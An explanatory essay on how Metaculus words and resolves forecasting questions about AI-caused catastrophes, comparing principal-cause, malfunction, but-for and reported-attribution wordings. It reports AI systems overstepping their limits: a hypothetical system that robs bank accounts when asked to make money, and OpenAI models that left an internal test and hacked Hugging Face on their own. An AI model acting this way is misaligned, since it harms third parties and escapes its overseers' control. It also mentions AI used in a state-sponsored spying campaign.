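# How Metaculus decides whether a catastrophe was caused by AI

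## How Metaculus questions are written and resolved

Metaculus is a website where anyone can sign up and forecast future events by giving probabilities. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. A user opens a question, such as whether some event will happen before January 1, 2030, enters a probability, and can revise it until the question closes. Once the outcome is clear, Metaculus settles the answer and scores everyone who took part. The site is not a prediction market, because nobody buys or sells shares in an outcome. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* makes this point by contrasting the site with Kalshi, where people trade on events.

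The headline figure for a question is the community prediction, which combines all current forecasts. Metaculus takes the median, the value with half the forecasters above it and half below, and gives recent forecasts more weight. In Metaculus's example, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. If the forecaster at 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%. Metaculus uses the median because one extreme forecast barely moves it. But if half the forecasters think a question includes crimes that people commit with AI and the other half think it doesn't, the median doesn't show this split. The site usually also shows the range of the middle half of forecasters, but a wide range may reflect disagreement about the future or about what the question means.

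This matters for Metaculus' questions on whether AI will cause a disaster. One of them, in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. The forecast stood at 25% in June 2026, with 468 forecasters. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what counts as "due to" an AI failure.

A much smaller disaster shows the difficulty. In a case from an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a person asks an AI system to make money without suggesting a method, and the system chooses to rob bank accounts. A Metaculus user worried about such cases might draft the question "Will AI cause a bank theft of more than $10 million before January 1, 2030?"

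### From draft to answer

Any logged-in user can submit a draft question. It needs a title, some background, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules that decide which answer is correct. Only the criteria count when the question is resolved. The background is there to help forecasters, although Metaculus says administrators may need it to interpret the criteria in rare cases and for some older questions.

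Elected volunteers called Community Moderators then review the draft, which typically takes a week or two, and send back whatever isn't ready. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to tell you definitively if the criteria had been met, a test they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. One of their examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because it is unclear how to define an AI's goal or tell one kind of goal from another. The bank question would be sent back because even a clairvoyant who had watched the whole theft and seen all the system's logs couldn't answer it without knowing what "cause" meant.

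The guidelines recommend replacing the grand question with several specific ones that someone can check. For the bank theft, these might be whether money left the accounts, whether an AI system made the transfers, and whether anyone had instructed it to. These questions leave out the word that made the original question interesting, and an author who wants to keep that word has to define it.

Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question after it opens, because people have already made forecasts based on the original text. Administrators can still issue a clarification, and are most willing to do so when the question is new, when its criteria conflict, or when they can fill a gap without changing the meaning much. It helps forecasters to report problems early, because Metaculus requires stronger evidence for a complaint if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. An administrator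 resolves the question, and can resolve it again if the first resolution turns out to be a mistake.

### The rules that matter for cause

Under the Metaculus guidelines, resolution criteria should leave "little room for discretion" in deciding the answer. Question writers should define their terms, consider edge cases and say what happens if a source disappears. This is especially important for questions about causation, because the facts of an event can be clear while its cause remains a matter of judgment.

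Only administrators can resolve questions, not moderators, question authors or a poll in the comments. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also accepts resolution by an outside publication, such as an official statistic. For questions that Metaculus thinks could rank in the top 1% for impact, it sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to choose the answer that best fits the criteria. A question about AI catastrophe is an obvious candidate for a council, but unless its text names one, the administrators decide.

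Metaculus's guidelines tell moderators to reject any question that would take more than about 15 minutes of an administrator's time, unless it is important enough to deserve more. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions that had already passed a strict filter for ambiguity. With AI assistance and careful checking, each took 13 minutes on average. The limit is therefore about right for an unambiguous question whose answer can be found. It is probably too short for a question about a bank theft in which the user, the developer and the bank all blame one another, so moderators would have to accept such a question under the exception for importance.

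Unless the author clearly indicates otherwise, Metaculus assumes that a question is about the "true answer" rather than what a particular source reports. Some questions are about the source itself, such as when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over, but more often the source is a convenient stand-in for the facts. If it proves inadequate, administrators try to find an equivalent. In the bank theft case, a newspaper headline saying that AI was responsible wouldn't be enough to resolve the question, because the administrator would have to check whether the headline was right. There is usually a better source for unemployment or rainfall, but there may be none for what caused an event, in which case the "true answer" depends on how the administrator interprets the criteria.

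The checklist also warns against questions that depend on somebody choosing particular words, unless the words are formal or well defined. One of its bad examples asks whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a lab in Hubei. Officials under pressure soften their language, and forecasters then argue over what it means. There is no reason to expect officials to be blunter about whether AI caused a disaster. A question's title also shouldn't make a stronger or weaker claim than its criteria do. "Will AI cause a bank theft?" would be a poor title for criteria that covered only malfunctions.

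Most of this still held in August 2026, when the checklist still left resolution to administrators and outside sources and kept the true-answer default. Metaculus' *Rules for Competitions* reserved the final resolution of every question to Metaculus "at its sole discretion". The 15-minute limit may have changed, since it comes from the November 2024 version of the guidelines. The guidelines' phrase about discretion comes from the same version, but in October 2025 Metaculus was still telling authors that a good question resolves unambiguously. The guidelines were still in use in April 2026, when SylvainChevalier (2026), in *Remove mentions of private questions from guidelines*, proposed an edit to drop a discontinued feature.

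### When there is no answer

A yes-or-no question can also resolve as Ambiguous or be annulled, and in either case nobody gets a score. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when it is unclear what happened, and annuls it when what happened is clear but the question is not. Until April 2023 it used "Ambiguous" for both.

Metaculus could resolve the bank question as Ambiguous or annul it. Suppose the system deleted its logs, and the user says he only asked for money but the police suspect he asked for more. Nobody knows what happened, so the question is Ambiguous. Now suppose everyone accepts surviving logs that show the user asked for money and the system came up with the theft. If the author never specified whether that counts as AI causing a theft, more evidence won't help, and Metaculus would probably have to annul the question.

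Metaculus gives a few common reasons for annulment. The author may not have foreseen an outcome, events may have violated an unstated assumption, or the criteria may be lopsided. A heavy burden of proof makes No more likely, which Metaculus accepts as long as there is a clear route to each answer. It tries to avoid questions that have no way to resolve No, where the only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment. Questions about AI as a cause mostly lean toward No, because someone has to establish the cause before the question can resolve Yes. A forecaster who gives such a question 3% may think that AI disasters are unlikely, or that they are fairly likely but hard to prove.

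Conditional questions ask what will be true if some other event happens first. On Metaculus' standard form for them, a question can also end without an answer because it is void if the first event doesn't happen.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. That figure covers questions of every kind, including many that can be resolved by checking a published number. Questions about what caused an event are probably annulled more often.

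### Letter and intent

Sometimes a question's criteria are clear but give an answer that nobody wanted. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls such questions misaligned rather than ambiguous. For example, the betting exchange Tradesports ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile, but the Department declined to confirm it, citing national security, so the contract paid out as No.

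The bank question would have the same problem if its criteria required a police finding that an AI system was the main cause. Police charge people, not software, and might never make such a finding, even about a theft that no person had planned. Without that finding, the question would resolve No as written even if AI systems had started robbing banks, which is what the author wanted to know about.

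Metaculus mostly follows the letter of a question's resolution criteria. It compares them to a legal contract. Forecasters read the text, agreed to be scored on it, and would have a fair complaint if an administrator later scored them on something else. If two careful readers interpret the text in different but equally reasonable ways, one of them will lose points through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions. Metaculus therefore follows a reasonable reading of the text wherever possible and annuls the question when there isn't one. The true-answer default gives some weight to the spirit of a question. Under it, an administrator resolving the missile contract could have looked for another source when the Department stayed silent, provided the text didn't rule that out.

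The case for resolving a question by its intent is that forecasts exist to inform people. A reader who sees "5%" beside a question about AI and bank theft takes it as a statement about AI and bank theft, and doesn't care about a quirk in the fine print. Gil's analysis looks at whom such a quirk harms. If forecasters see it coming, they forecast the quirk, and the reader gets a number about the wrong thing. If they don't, the reader gets a useful number, but the forecasters get an unfair score. In the missile case, the traders seem to have been betting on the missile, so they were the ones harmed.

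A trusted arbiter could resolve a question according to its spirit. Gil thinks this can work better than tight wording when tight wording is likely to miss the point, and that some vagueness then helps because it gives the arbiter room for judgment. But forecasters must then predict the arbiter's decision. That isn't very hard for a question about a missile, since everyone knows what the question was meant to capture. It is much harder for a question about cause, because two honest administrators could study the same bank theft and disagree, and a forecaster would have to guess which of them will resolve the question.

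One compromise is to use intent to choose between readings when the text is unclear, but never to override clear text. This is sensible but limited, because people also disagree about which texts are clear. "Caused by AI", for example, can seem clear until someone has to apply it to an actual case.

### What "caused by AI" can mean

Whether a harm was misuse or AI failure is a separate matter from the rule for counting it. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI system. AI failure is harm that arises because an AI system does something its operators did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides AI failure into misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and accidents, where harm follows from a decision whose consequences nobody realized. The bank theft is an AI failure whether or not the system knew that its user wouldn't want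 a robbery. If the user had ordered the robbery, it would have been misuse, though the transfers and the empty accounts might look exactly the same.

As to the rule, Metaculus' questions about AI disasters draw on four wordings.

Principal-cause wording counts an event only if AI was its main cause. The bank case is probably a Yes, because the system chose the crime. But the user started the system and may have left it unsupervised, and the developer may have skipped tests that would have caught the problem. Someone who thinks the user's and developer's actions mattered most could answer No without getting any facts wrong.

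Under malfunction wording, an event counts only if an AI system behaved unexpectedly. The theft surprised the user, but it may not have surprised the developer if earlier tests had shown that the system could attack banks, so a careful question writer would specify whose expectations matter. One could also argue that nothing malfunctioned, since the system was told to make money and did so.

But-for wording counts an event if it would not have happened, or would have been very unlikely, without AI. A user who only wanted some money would have been very unlikely to rob a bank by himself, so the answer is Yes. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone intended. If the user had ordered the theft and couldn't have managed it alone, the answer would still be Yes under but-for wording, but it would be No under malfunction wording because the system did what it was told. If he had ordered the theft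 but was a skilled hacker who could easily have done it himself, the answer would be No under both wordings.

Under reported-attribution wording, an event counts if it is widely blamed on AI. An administrator can check this quickly, which is a major advantage given the 15-minute limit. But the answer then depends on how journalists and officials describe the event. "AI empties bank accounts" and "Man empties bank accounts using AI" could both be accurate headlines for the same theft, but only the first clearly blames the AI.

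## The Ragnarök question on AI and global catastrophe

The Ragnarök series, named after the end of the world in Norse mythology, is a set of Metaculus questions about how likely a global catastrophe is and what would cause it. Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the AI research group Epoch, started the series in October 2018 under the username Tamay. His headline question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), resolves Yes if the population falls by at least 10% in any period of five years or less, which is the series' definition of a global catastrophe. With a little over 8 billion people alive, deaths would have to outnumber births by more than 800 million. For comparison, the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population.

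Besiroglu left cause out of the headline question and put it in a group of conditional questions. Each is about whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a particular cause: nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change or geoengineering, nanotechnology, or AI. He later added natural pandemics and "other risks". Most causes also have a question on whether a catastrophe of that kind would reduce the population by 95% or more, which the series treats as near extinction.

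To combine the answers, Metaculus multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that AI is the cause if one occurs, which gives the chance of an AI catastrophe. It then multiplies that by the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people to get the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity. In February 2021, Metaculus published a table of these products for each cause, based on 1,820 predictions.

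### Failure or deployment

The title of the AI question doesn't match its resolution criteria. The title requires the catastrophe to be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode", while the criteria count a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". In engineering, a failure mode is a way something can stop working as it should. A swarm of AI-controlled drones that kills exactly the people its owner wanted dead has not failed, so the title seems to exclude it, but the criteria could cover it because the owner deployed it.

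Two decent arguments support following the title and excluding misuse. Besiroglu used "failure-mode" in his titles for AI and nanotechnology but not in those for "nuclear war" and "biotechnology or bioengineered organisms", so he presumably chose the term deliberately. The background text also opens with machines outperforming humans and the prospect of superintelligence, which people usually bring up to introduce the danger of losing control of an AI system rather than the danger of terrorists using one.

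I think the case for including misuse is stronger, though, and it starts with the rule that only the criteria count.

The word "deployment" doesn't imply any particular intention, since people deploy weapons as well as tools. Besiroglu's companion question, on when an AI catastrophe would happen, calls the event an "AI-failure-mode" but resolves on a catastrophe principally due to the deployment of AI systems. He seems to have used "failure-mode" loosely, for whatever the criteria cover. Metaculus' questions about smaller AI malfunctions exclude disasters that a person ordered, but this one does not.

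An administrator who answered No for the drone swarm because nothing had failed would be letting the title override the criteria. Some forecasters have probably read only the title. Their probabilities will tend to be too low for the question as written, because the broad reading counts every catastrophe that the narrow one does and some others.

The word "deployment" may also exclude some catastrophes caused by AI. If a system escaped from a laboratory during testing and caused a catastrophe, a strict reader could say that nobody had deployed it because its developers never released it, even though this would be a clear case of AI failure.

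### What makes a cause the principal one

Suppose an AI early-warning system mistakes a rocket launch for a missile attack. Officers check the alert, believe it and fire, and the nuclear war that follows kills a billion people. Those deaths would not have happened if the AI system had read the launch correctly, if the officers had held their fire, or if their governments had never built the weapons. Because each cause was necessary, an administrator could not work out from the facts of the war what percentage each one contributed.

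"Principally" is the series' version of principal-cause wording, and it leaves open which other causes AI should be compared with. If the comparison is between technologies, the alternative to AI is nuclear weapons. If human decisions also count, the officers may bear more responsibility than either technology. The wording also doesn't specify how large AI's share of the responsibility must be. An administrator might somehow decide that the AI system bore 40%, and the officers and their governments 30% each. AI would then be the largest cause but account for less than half of the total, and "principally" can mean either the largest share or more than half.

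Misuse raises the same difficulty. Suppose a cult uses an AI system to design a virus that kills a billion people. The criteria don't exclude this just because the cult meant to do it, but many people would call the cult the principal cause. The answer probably depends on how much the system did. If the cult had a trained virologist who used a chatbot to edit her notes, No is the sensible answer. If its members knew no biology and the system planned the whole project, Yes is reasonable, although the members were still the ones who wanted to kill everyone.

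The security researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to make this kind of wording more definite. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that people make confident claims about AI that are too vague to refute, and offers about 30 questions that events can settle. One is how many thousand deaths, or billion dollars of damage, an AI system will cause within three days. According to Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, his rule is that the system must be the "primary cause", which forecasters can think of as "who is legally (or morally) at fault".

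Carlini illustrates the rule with a bridge collapse. The deaths count if an AI system designed the bridge and no human reviewed the design. They don't count if a human engineer worked with an AI system known to make mistakes, then reviewed the design and signed off on it, because the collapse is then the engineer's fault. Deaths in crashes where a self-driving car was at fault also count.

In ordinary English, "primary" and "principal" mean much the same, but Carlini supplied a test that gives fairly clear results in the harder cases. The cult is at fault for the virus, so that catastrophe doesn't count. The officers checked the alert before firing, which puts them in the engineer's position, so the nuclear war doesn't count either. It would count if the system had launched the missiles itself without anyone reviewing the decision. Carlini also defines an AI system as one that works without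 human input, which makes misuse even less likely to count.

This approach is clear, but a signature is enough to exclude a disaster from the count, even if the engineer approves 200 designs a day and has no time to check them. Legal and moral responsibility can also differ. A court might hold the manufacturer liable for a crash that nobody at the company could reasonably have prevented, and software can't be a defendant. Fault is a useful guide for bridges and cars, where insurers, inspectors and courts can work it out, but there may be no functioning court after a catastrophe on the Ragnarök scale.

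### The forecasts

In autumn 2024, the Metaculus community prediction on the AI question was 35%, with 368 forecasters. The mean was higher, at 40.2%, because some forecasters were very confident that AI would be the cause. By early 2025 the community prediction was 36.9%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%. In March 2025 it was down to 30%, with a middle half from 10% to 66.6%. In June 2026 it was 25%, with 468 forecasters.

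The number of forecasters rose only from 380 to 384 during the drop in early 2025, so newcomers can't explain much of it. Some existing forecasters must have changed their minds, but perhaps not many. When opinion is this spread out, few forecasts are near the median, and a handful of revisions can move it a long way.

The forecast on whether an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people is even less stable. It was 68% in October 2024, with 226 forecasters, and 45% around the end of that year, with 241. The middle half of the forecasts then ranged from 13% to 86%. It is hard to think of anything people learned about the deadliness of AI in late 2024 that would justify that 23-point fall. The forecast was 22% in August 2025 and 30% in June 2026. The headline forecast has been much steadier, at 30% in October 2024 and 35% in both August 2025 and June 2026.

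At one point in early 2025, the AI question stood at 40% and the headline question at 33%. Multiplying them gives the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100:

0.40 × 0.33 = 0.132, or 13.2%.

With the June 2026 forecasts, the result is 0.25 × 0.35, or about 8.8%. Multiplying by the 30% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people gives about a 2.6% chance of near extinction.

The AI question measures AI's share of the danger, so its forecast can fall even if people don't think AI is safer. If nuclear war becomes more likely, for example, AI's share shrinks even if the risk from AI stays the same. Between October 2024 and June 2026, the share fell by about a third, from 37% to 25%. The share multiplied by the headline forecast fell by only about a fifth, from 11.1% to 8.8%, because the headline forecast rose.

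These products are less precise than they look. In August 2025, the middle half of forecasts on Tamay's headline question ranged from 10% to 60%. Multiplying the low end of that range by the low end of the March 2025 range for AI gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, while multiplying the high ends gives 40%. The result also depends on how forecasts are combined. In September 2023, a version of the calculation that gave more weight to forecasters with good track records gave a 6.2% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3.4% chance of near extinction from AI.

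### Why the causes add up to more than 100%

If the seven causes cover every possibility and each catastrophe has exactly one of them, their forecasts should add up to 100%. The forecasts below come from Metaculus and cover nuclear war (June 2025), biotechnology and nanotechnology (July 2025), climate, natural pandemics, other risks and AI. The AI figure is the one from June 2026.

| Cause | Forecast | Forecasters |
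|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 468 |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 222 |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 272 |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 33 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 283 |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 77 |
| Nanotechnology | 2.5% | – |
| **Total** | **112.1%** | |

The gap has been wider. When AI stood at 34% and nuclear war at 30%, the seven forecasts came to 132%.

The totals may exceed 100% because some catastrophes count under two headings. The cult's virus could count as both an AI and a biotechnology catastrophe, and the war that began with a false alarm as both AI and nuclear war. If every catastrophe falls under at least one heading, a total of 112% means that about one in eight falls under two, which is plausible. A total of 132% would require about one in three. But the word "principally" should prevent most double counting, since it is hard for one event to have two main causes. Forecasters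 who expect a lot of overlap are probably reading the word loosely.

The century could also have more than one catastrophe, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. Metaculus' 2021 table allows for this by treating the causes as independent risks when it calculates a total. Applying that method to the forecasts above, with a 35% chance of any catastrophe, gives probabilities from about 9% for AI down to about 1% for nanotechnology. The chance that at least one of the seven happens is then about 33%, slightly below the headline forecast. Repeated catastrophes could therefore account for the whole excess, provided that each question counts any catastrophe before 2100. But the titles, such as "If a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to" AI, seem to refer to a single event, and an administrator might well resolve each question after the first catastrophe.

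The simplest explanation is that different people answered each question. Metaculus does not require their answers to be consistent, and 468 people forecast on AI while only 33 forecast on other risks. The smaller group's forecast adds 20.6 points to the total. If a larger group had put other risks at 8%, the sum would be just under 100%.

Medians may not add up to 100% even when the same people answer every question and each person's forecasts are consistent. For example, suppose one forecaster splits her probability equally between AI and nuclear war, another between AI and biotechnology, and a third between nuclear war and biotechnology. Each forecaster's probabilities total 100%, but the median for every cause is 50%, so the medians add up to 150%. An excess of 12 points is therefore weak evidence that anyone made a mistake, but it does mean the 25% for AI can't be read as a share of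 a 100% total.

### Keeping score after a catastrophe

Forecasters have long worried about questions like these. On Metaculus' question about human extinction by 2100, one commenter suggested, half joking, that the best strategy is to enter the lowest possible probability, because forecasters who do so get the points if humanity survives, and nobody will be around to care if it doesn't.

In a public discussion of that comment, another forecaster replied that the incentive is tiny, because the person will almost certainly be dead by 2100, or Metaculus will be gone, or the points will no longer matter to them. A participant roughly estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that the user still cares. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 1 in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the incentive. This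 is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it also means that the points give people almost no reason to put effort into an accurate forecast.

The worry still applies to the Ragnarök questions, but less than to extinction, since a catastrophe that kills 10% of people leaves 90% who could resolve the question. Suppose Metaculus would survive any catastrophe that killed less than 95% of people and none that killed more, and that 5% of catastrophes not caused by AI would kill more than 95%. Under the June 2026 forecasts for AI, 25 out of 100 catastrophes would be due to AI, and 17.5 of those would leave someone to resolve the question. About 71 of the other 75 would too. AI would then account for about 20% of the catastrophes that anyone could score, so a forecaster who cared only about points would enter 20% instead of 25%.

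The same forecaster should enter a probability close to zero on whether an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people, because under that assumption they could earn points only if the question resolved No. Few people seem to do this, since three-quarters of forecasters were at 13% or higher around the end of 2024. Carelessness is probably a bigger problem for these questions than strategic forecasting.

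One remedy is to ask a question that people can expect to see resolved. In November 2018, Metaculus (2018) opened a question on whether the site will still predict by 2040 that AI poses a global catastrophic risk. The forecast later stood at 85%, with 145 forecasters and the middle half of their predictions between 65% and 90%. Many of them should live to see their scores, but those scores will depend on how well they predicted the views of other forecasters, who could still be worried in 2040 about a danger that never arrives.

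## Smaller disasters: malfunction, misuse and public blame

Metaculus also has two questions about much smaller AI disasters, both with a deadline at the start of 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, in 2021 dollars. The other requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, somewhat more than Hurricane Katrina cost.

### How "malfunction" got into the question

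The question about smaller disasters began as a draft in August 2021. Its author asked an online forum how to word a question about "fire alarms", disasters that would alert the public to the danger of AI systems with the wrong goals. The draft was about "an event precipitated by AI" that met the thresholds for deaths or damage.

One commenter brought up the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor on each plane. MCAS wasn't AI, and it did roughly what Boeing had designed it to do. The commenter imagined a similar system with some AI in it. The AI might be untrustworthy, or it might work reasonably well in a plane whose designers should never have relied on it that way. The draft would have counted crashes of either kind, but only a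 crash caused by untrustworthy AI would be much of a warning about AI.

The published question is about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction". Its criteria require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that a human ordered the system to cause and disasters due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly. An AI version of MCAS would probably not count, because its designers would expect it to push the nose down when the sensor reading was too high, and relying on one sensor was arguably negligent.

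Another reply to the draft was that there can be no fire alarm for AI, because people can always argue about what a warning means. The published criteria narrow that argument, but people can still disagree about whether the behavior was unexpected and whether someone was negligent.

The malfunction rule handles some odd cases well. In January 2025, technology companies lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular. Someone could have argued under the draft that AI had precipitated $1 trillion in damage. That argument fails under the published criteria because investors were reacting to a model that worked.

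But the rule also leaves out misuse, which may be a large part of the danger. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* describes a survey in which 272 experts gave a 21% chance that people using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or other mass harm would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The survey's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

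War is another large category that the rule mostly excludes. In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Its members' answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One of them gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving in that time, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't:

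0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, or 40%.

That forecaster assumed AI-powered wars count. Another commenter in the group was unsure whether they should. Under the malfunction rule, a war in which AI weapons hit the targets generals had chosen wouldn't count, however many people it killed.

### An 80% forecast

In early 2025, the community prediction was 80% for the smaller question and 25% for the larger one. In the latest available figures, from around October 2025, the smaller question was still at 80%, with 141 forecasters. The larger one had risen to 40%, but with only 41 forecasters.

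Any disaster that meets the larger thresholds also meets the smaller ones. The October forecasts therefore imply that if the smaller question resolves Yes, there is an even chance that the larger one will too. That seems high for a disaster on the scale of Katrina, but many of the larger question's forecasters are probably thinking of deaths, since its death threshold is only 10 times higher than the smaller question's, while its damage threshold is 200 times higher.

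The 80% also looks high next to a more recent survey. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 70%. Metaculus forecasters gave a higher probability even though their question requires a malfunction, sets the death threshold twice as high and has a deadline 19 years earlier. The most likely explanation is that their question's damage threshold is only a hundredth as high.

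Ordinary software can already do $1 billion in damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and one insurer estimated that it cost the largest US companies more than $5 billion. If an AI coding tool had written that update, the disaster might count as an AI malfunction, because the tool would have made a mistake that nobody expected. But CrowdStrike sent the update to its customers all at once instead of trying it on a few first, and an administrator could call that negligence.

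In almost any big failure, someone could have tested more or watched more closely, so very few failures would count under a strict reading of the negligence exclusion. Forecasters who give 80% presumably expect a lenient reading, unless they have overlooked the exclusion.

### Self-driving cars that save lives

A commenter on Samotsvety's forecasts noticed that deaths caused by self-driving cars might make the larger question resolve Yes, even if the cars had made the roads much safer. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If self-driving cars replaced human drivers everywhere and were a thousand times safer, they would still kill about 1,200 people a year, which is above the threshold of 1,000.

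Another commenter replied that this would be ambitious by 2032 and that a Yes would go against the spirit of the question. But the smaller question requires only 100 deaths, so a much smaller change would be enough. Human drivers in the United States have recently killed about 42,000 people a year. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were ten times safer, they would prevent about 3,800 deaths a year but still kill about 420 people, enough to pass the smaller threshold in about three months.

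I would still answer No. The question is about "an event", and crashes months apart on different roads aren't one event in any normal sense. I also doubt that the deaths are unexpected. The company knows roughly how many cars will crash, even though it can't predict which ones, and it put the cars on the road because human drivers would crash more often.

A bad software update that made thousands of cars run red lights on the same afternoon, killing 150 people, would be a single event and a clear malfunction. The answer should be Yes even if the same cars had saved thousands of lives that year, because the question's threshold is for deaths, not deaths minus lives saved. The answer would be No if the company had skipped its usual tests, since that would be negligence.

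Question writers can easily specify whether to add up the harm from separate crashes. On Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* excludes cumulative damage, while *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* includes cumulative deaths from self-driving cars, even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

### The Hugging Face breach

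In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, indicates that no human ordered the hack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended and attributes them to the models' attempts to solve the test.

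The behavior was clearly unexpected, and the exclusion for human orders doesn't apply. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, but nobody had told them to attack another company, just as nobody told the system in the bank theft to rob a bank.

Negligence is harder to judge. OpenAI had isolated the test from the internet, but it had also turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The models had already behaved unexpectedly in May, and they caused an outage in early July. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the breach as unsafe. The breach should fail the cause rule if staff saw the danger in the earlier incidents at the time and carried on anyway, but it probably passes if they only understood those incidents afterwards.

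The damage threshold is much easier to apply. There is no sign that anybody died, and Axios mentions no financial loss. Investors valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, so $1 billion in damage would have been more than a fifth of that. The breach therefore wouldn't resolve the smaller question Yes, whatever an administrator decided about negligence. It is still close to the kind of warning the question's author was looking for in 2021.

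### When the press decides

An administrator who had to rule on OpenAI's negligence might need internal messages and test records, and might take much longer than 15 minutes. Wording based on reported attribution avoids this. For *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) to resolve Yes, people had to have "widely attributed" such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025, so an administrator only had to check costs and read the news.

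This standard relies on the press, which can be wrong. If most newspapers blamed AI for a blackout and an engineer later traced it to a fallen tree, the blackout would still have been "widely attributed" to AI. If an AI system caused a blackout and hid its role, the question would resolve No. Metaculus' default of resolving to the true answer doesn't help, because the true answer here depends on what people said. Journalists who are excited about AI will also mention it where they would once have written "hackers", so the chance of a Yes can rise even if the attacks stay the same.

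The question resolved No in January 2025. The final forecast from 84 forecasters was 0.5%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.1% to 1%. Forecasts this low are unsurprising, since the deadline had almost arrived and nothing had happened.

Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had the same deadline and also resolved No, with a final forecast of 0.4% from 132 forecasters. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The question's damage threshold was far lower. According to Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs*, which reproduces the criteria, one death or $10 million in damage was enough. An attack also qualified if it stopped a hospital, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million from carrying out its basic functions.

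This question also relied on the press, but credible sources only had to report that an attack using LLMs had done the damage. They didn't have to agree on who or what was to blame. The full title required the attack to use LLMs "in some important way", but the criteria didn't, so a trivial use of a chatbot might have been enough. One Manifold user asked whether phishing would count if an LLM had written far more emails than a small team could, but nobody answered.

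### Did the resolutions test anything?

Plenty of cyberattacks in 2024 did enough damage to qualify for the infrastructure question. In February, hackers shut down Change Healthcare, which handles a large share of US medical payments, and its owner put the cost for the year at about $3 billion. That was enough if a payment network counts as infrastructure. But the hackers got in with stolen login details, and there was no serious case for blaming AI. The answer would have been No under "widely attributed", principal-cause, malfunction or but-for wording, so we can't judge the wording from that result.

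The LLM question may have come closer to a real test. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, disrupted several hospitals in 2024, and hackers were already using chatbots to write phishing emails. Quite possibly, one of those emails let the attackers into a hospital. But without a credible report of this, the question had to resolve No. Victims rarely know who or what wrote an email, so a chatbot's role in such an attack may have gone unnoticed.

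Later questions used tighter wording. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal role* (2025) replaced "in some important way" with "an important causal role", which would exclude an attack that merely involved a chatbot. Its forecast was 19% at one point, but it came from only three forecasters and so means very little.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor* (2025) covered attacks that disrupted vital infrastructure before July 2026. It listed AI-generated phishing as a use of AI that could count, and it also accepted any credible report that called an attack "AI-enabled" or something similar. A two-hour outage or a $1 million loss could be enough disruption, but a government, a security firm or another recognized body had to link the attack to a state.

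The question still resolved No, and its final forecast was 4%. A month before the question opened, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of a spying campaign. A similar campaign would easily have met the requirements for AI and for a state actor, but it would not have counted because the question excluded spying that didn't disrupt anything.

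## But-for wording, and how much wording changes the forecast

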